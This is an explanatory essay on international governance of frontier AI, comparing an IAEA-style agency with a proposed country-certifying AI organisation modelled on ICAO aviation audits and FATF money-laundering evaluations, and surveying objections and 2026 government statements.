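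Peer review relies on candour, and a host will be less frank with a reviewer who might report it to the Security Council. An AI agency could both run peer reviews and report violations only if it kept the two teams and their files separate.

In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, argues that an AI agency like the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Martin and Kelly are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that limits on developing and releasing frontier AI can be set so that outsiders can verify and audit them.

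Both may be right about different stages. Only a few companies can train the most capable models today, and they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it on far less equipment, so inspectors have no particular site to visit.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives two other reasons for not copying the IAEA. The first is that inspectors from an international body might learn a leading company's secrets and pass them on, as is believed to have happened with nuclear technology through the IAEA. The second is that the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, whereas the leading AI states are competing with one another.

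They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Military AI would be outside its scope. The scheme would work in five steps:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each government puts them into law, for example by licensing AI companies, large data centres and models whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ calculations.
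3. The organisation checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the government can enforce it.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods that involve AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them chips.
5. A country has to adopt these trade rules itself in order to keep its certificate.

Punishing a state that breaks a treaty usually takes political effort, and each state would rather leave it to the others. The last step is meant to solve this by putting the punishment in national law beforehand, so that a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties with a trade component much more likely to achieve their aims than those without one.

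A small country that couldn't afford its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. A powerful country would keep foreign inspectors out of its laboratories. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but the certificate would then depend on the honesty of that country's regulator.

### Aviation and money laundering

The proposal draws on two organisations whose reviews are much harder to refuse than an IAEA security mission. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well its member states supervise aviation. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sends officials from other countries to assess how well a state fights money laundering.

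| | IAEA security mission | ICAO safety audit | FATF evaluation | Proposed AI organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a state decline? | Yes, because missions are by invitation | No, because audits come with membership | No, because evaluation comes with membership | Yes, but it would lose trade |
| What reviewers assess | Practice against IAEA guidance | The state's supervision of aviation | Its laws, and how well they work | Its laws, and its capacity to enforce them |
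| Who learns the result | The host | The public | The public | Other states at least, since they act on the certificate |
| What a bad result can cost | Nothing automatic | Other countries may ban its airlines | A place on the "grey" or "black" list | Trade in AI products and chips |

ICAO cannot ground airlines, but governments use its standards to decide whose aircraft to admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet them, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country does not. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials. The country resolved a serious safety concern, and both the training and the threat of restrictions on its airlines seem to have contributed.

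ICAO publishes much less about its separate audits of aviation security, for the same reason that nuclear hosts keep their reports secret. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for publishing the results of safety reviews than for publishing the weaknesses in an AI company's defences against theft. Nilsson and colleagues suggested ICAO as an inspiration for nuclear security too. They noted that the Netherlands and Hungary, like Canada, had published reviewers' findings about their national rules, which reveal less than findings about a specific site.

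FATF comes closest to solving the problem of laws that aren't enforced. It rates a country's laws separately from their effectiveness, which it judges against 11 "immediate outcomes". A country can therefore score well for making money laundering a crime and badly for hardly ever prosecuting anyone. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could likewise assess a company's safety framework separately from what its staff do. Effectiveness is still hard to judge, because nobody knows how much laundering goes undetected or how many incidents an AI company has missed.

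### Replies to the proposal

The trade ban is the weakest part of the plan for AI. An aircraft is registered and has to land somewhere, so an airport can turn it away. Software can cross borders without passing through a checkpoint, and a car maker may not know which model a supplier used to write a component's code. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect export controls would have to change.

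Refusing a certificate would also be hardest for the countries where it mattered most. Other countries lose little by banning a small state's airlines, but most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese. An organisation that refused to certify either country would be asking its members to give up products their own businesses use every day. If it never refused either one, the certificate would mean little. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few large markets could set off a cascade that weakened the agreement or caused it to collapse.

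The technical standards would also go out of date. The threshold of 10²⁴ calculations was an example from 2023, and the authors warned that it would have to change as companies learned to train better models with less computing. Setting a new threshold might require knowing the companies' latest methods, which they would be reluctant to share with an international body.

### What governments have done since

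Governments have mostly made statements. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards (Stan). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In November the UN secretary-general urged states to set up AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*).

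Aviation suggests that countries can agree quickly once they depend on one another's safety, but aviation also had physical borders where countries could enforce the rules. AI governance does not yet have a common standard or such a border, and national powers are still incomplete. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists the gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of a power to stop a dangerous system.
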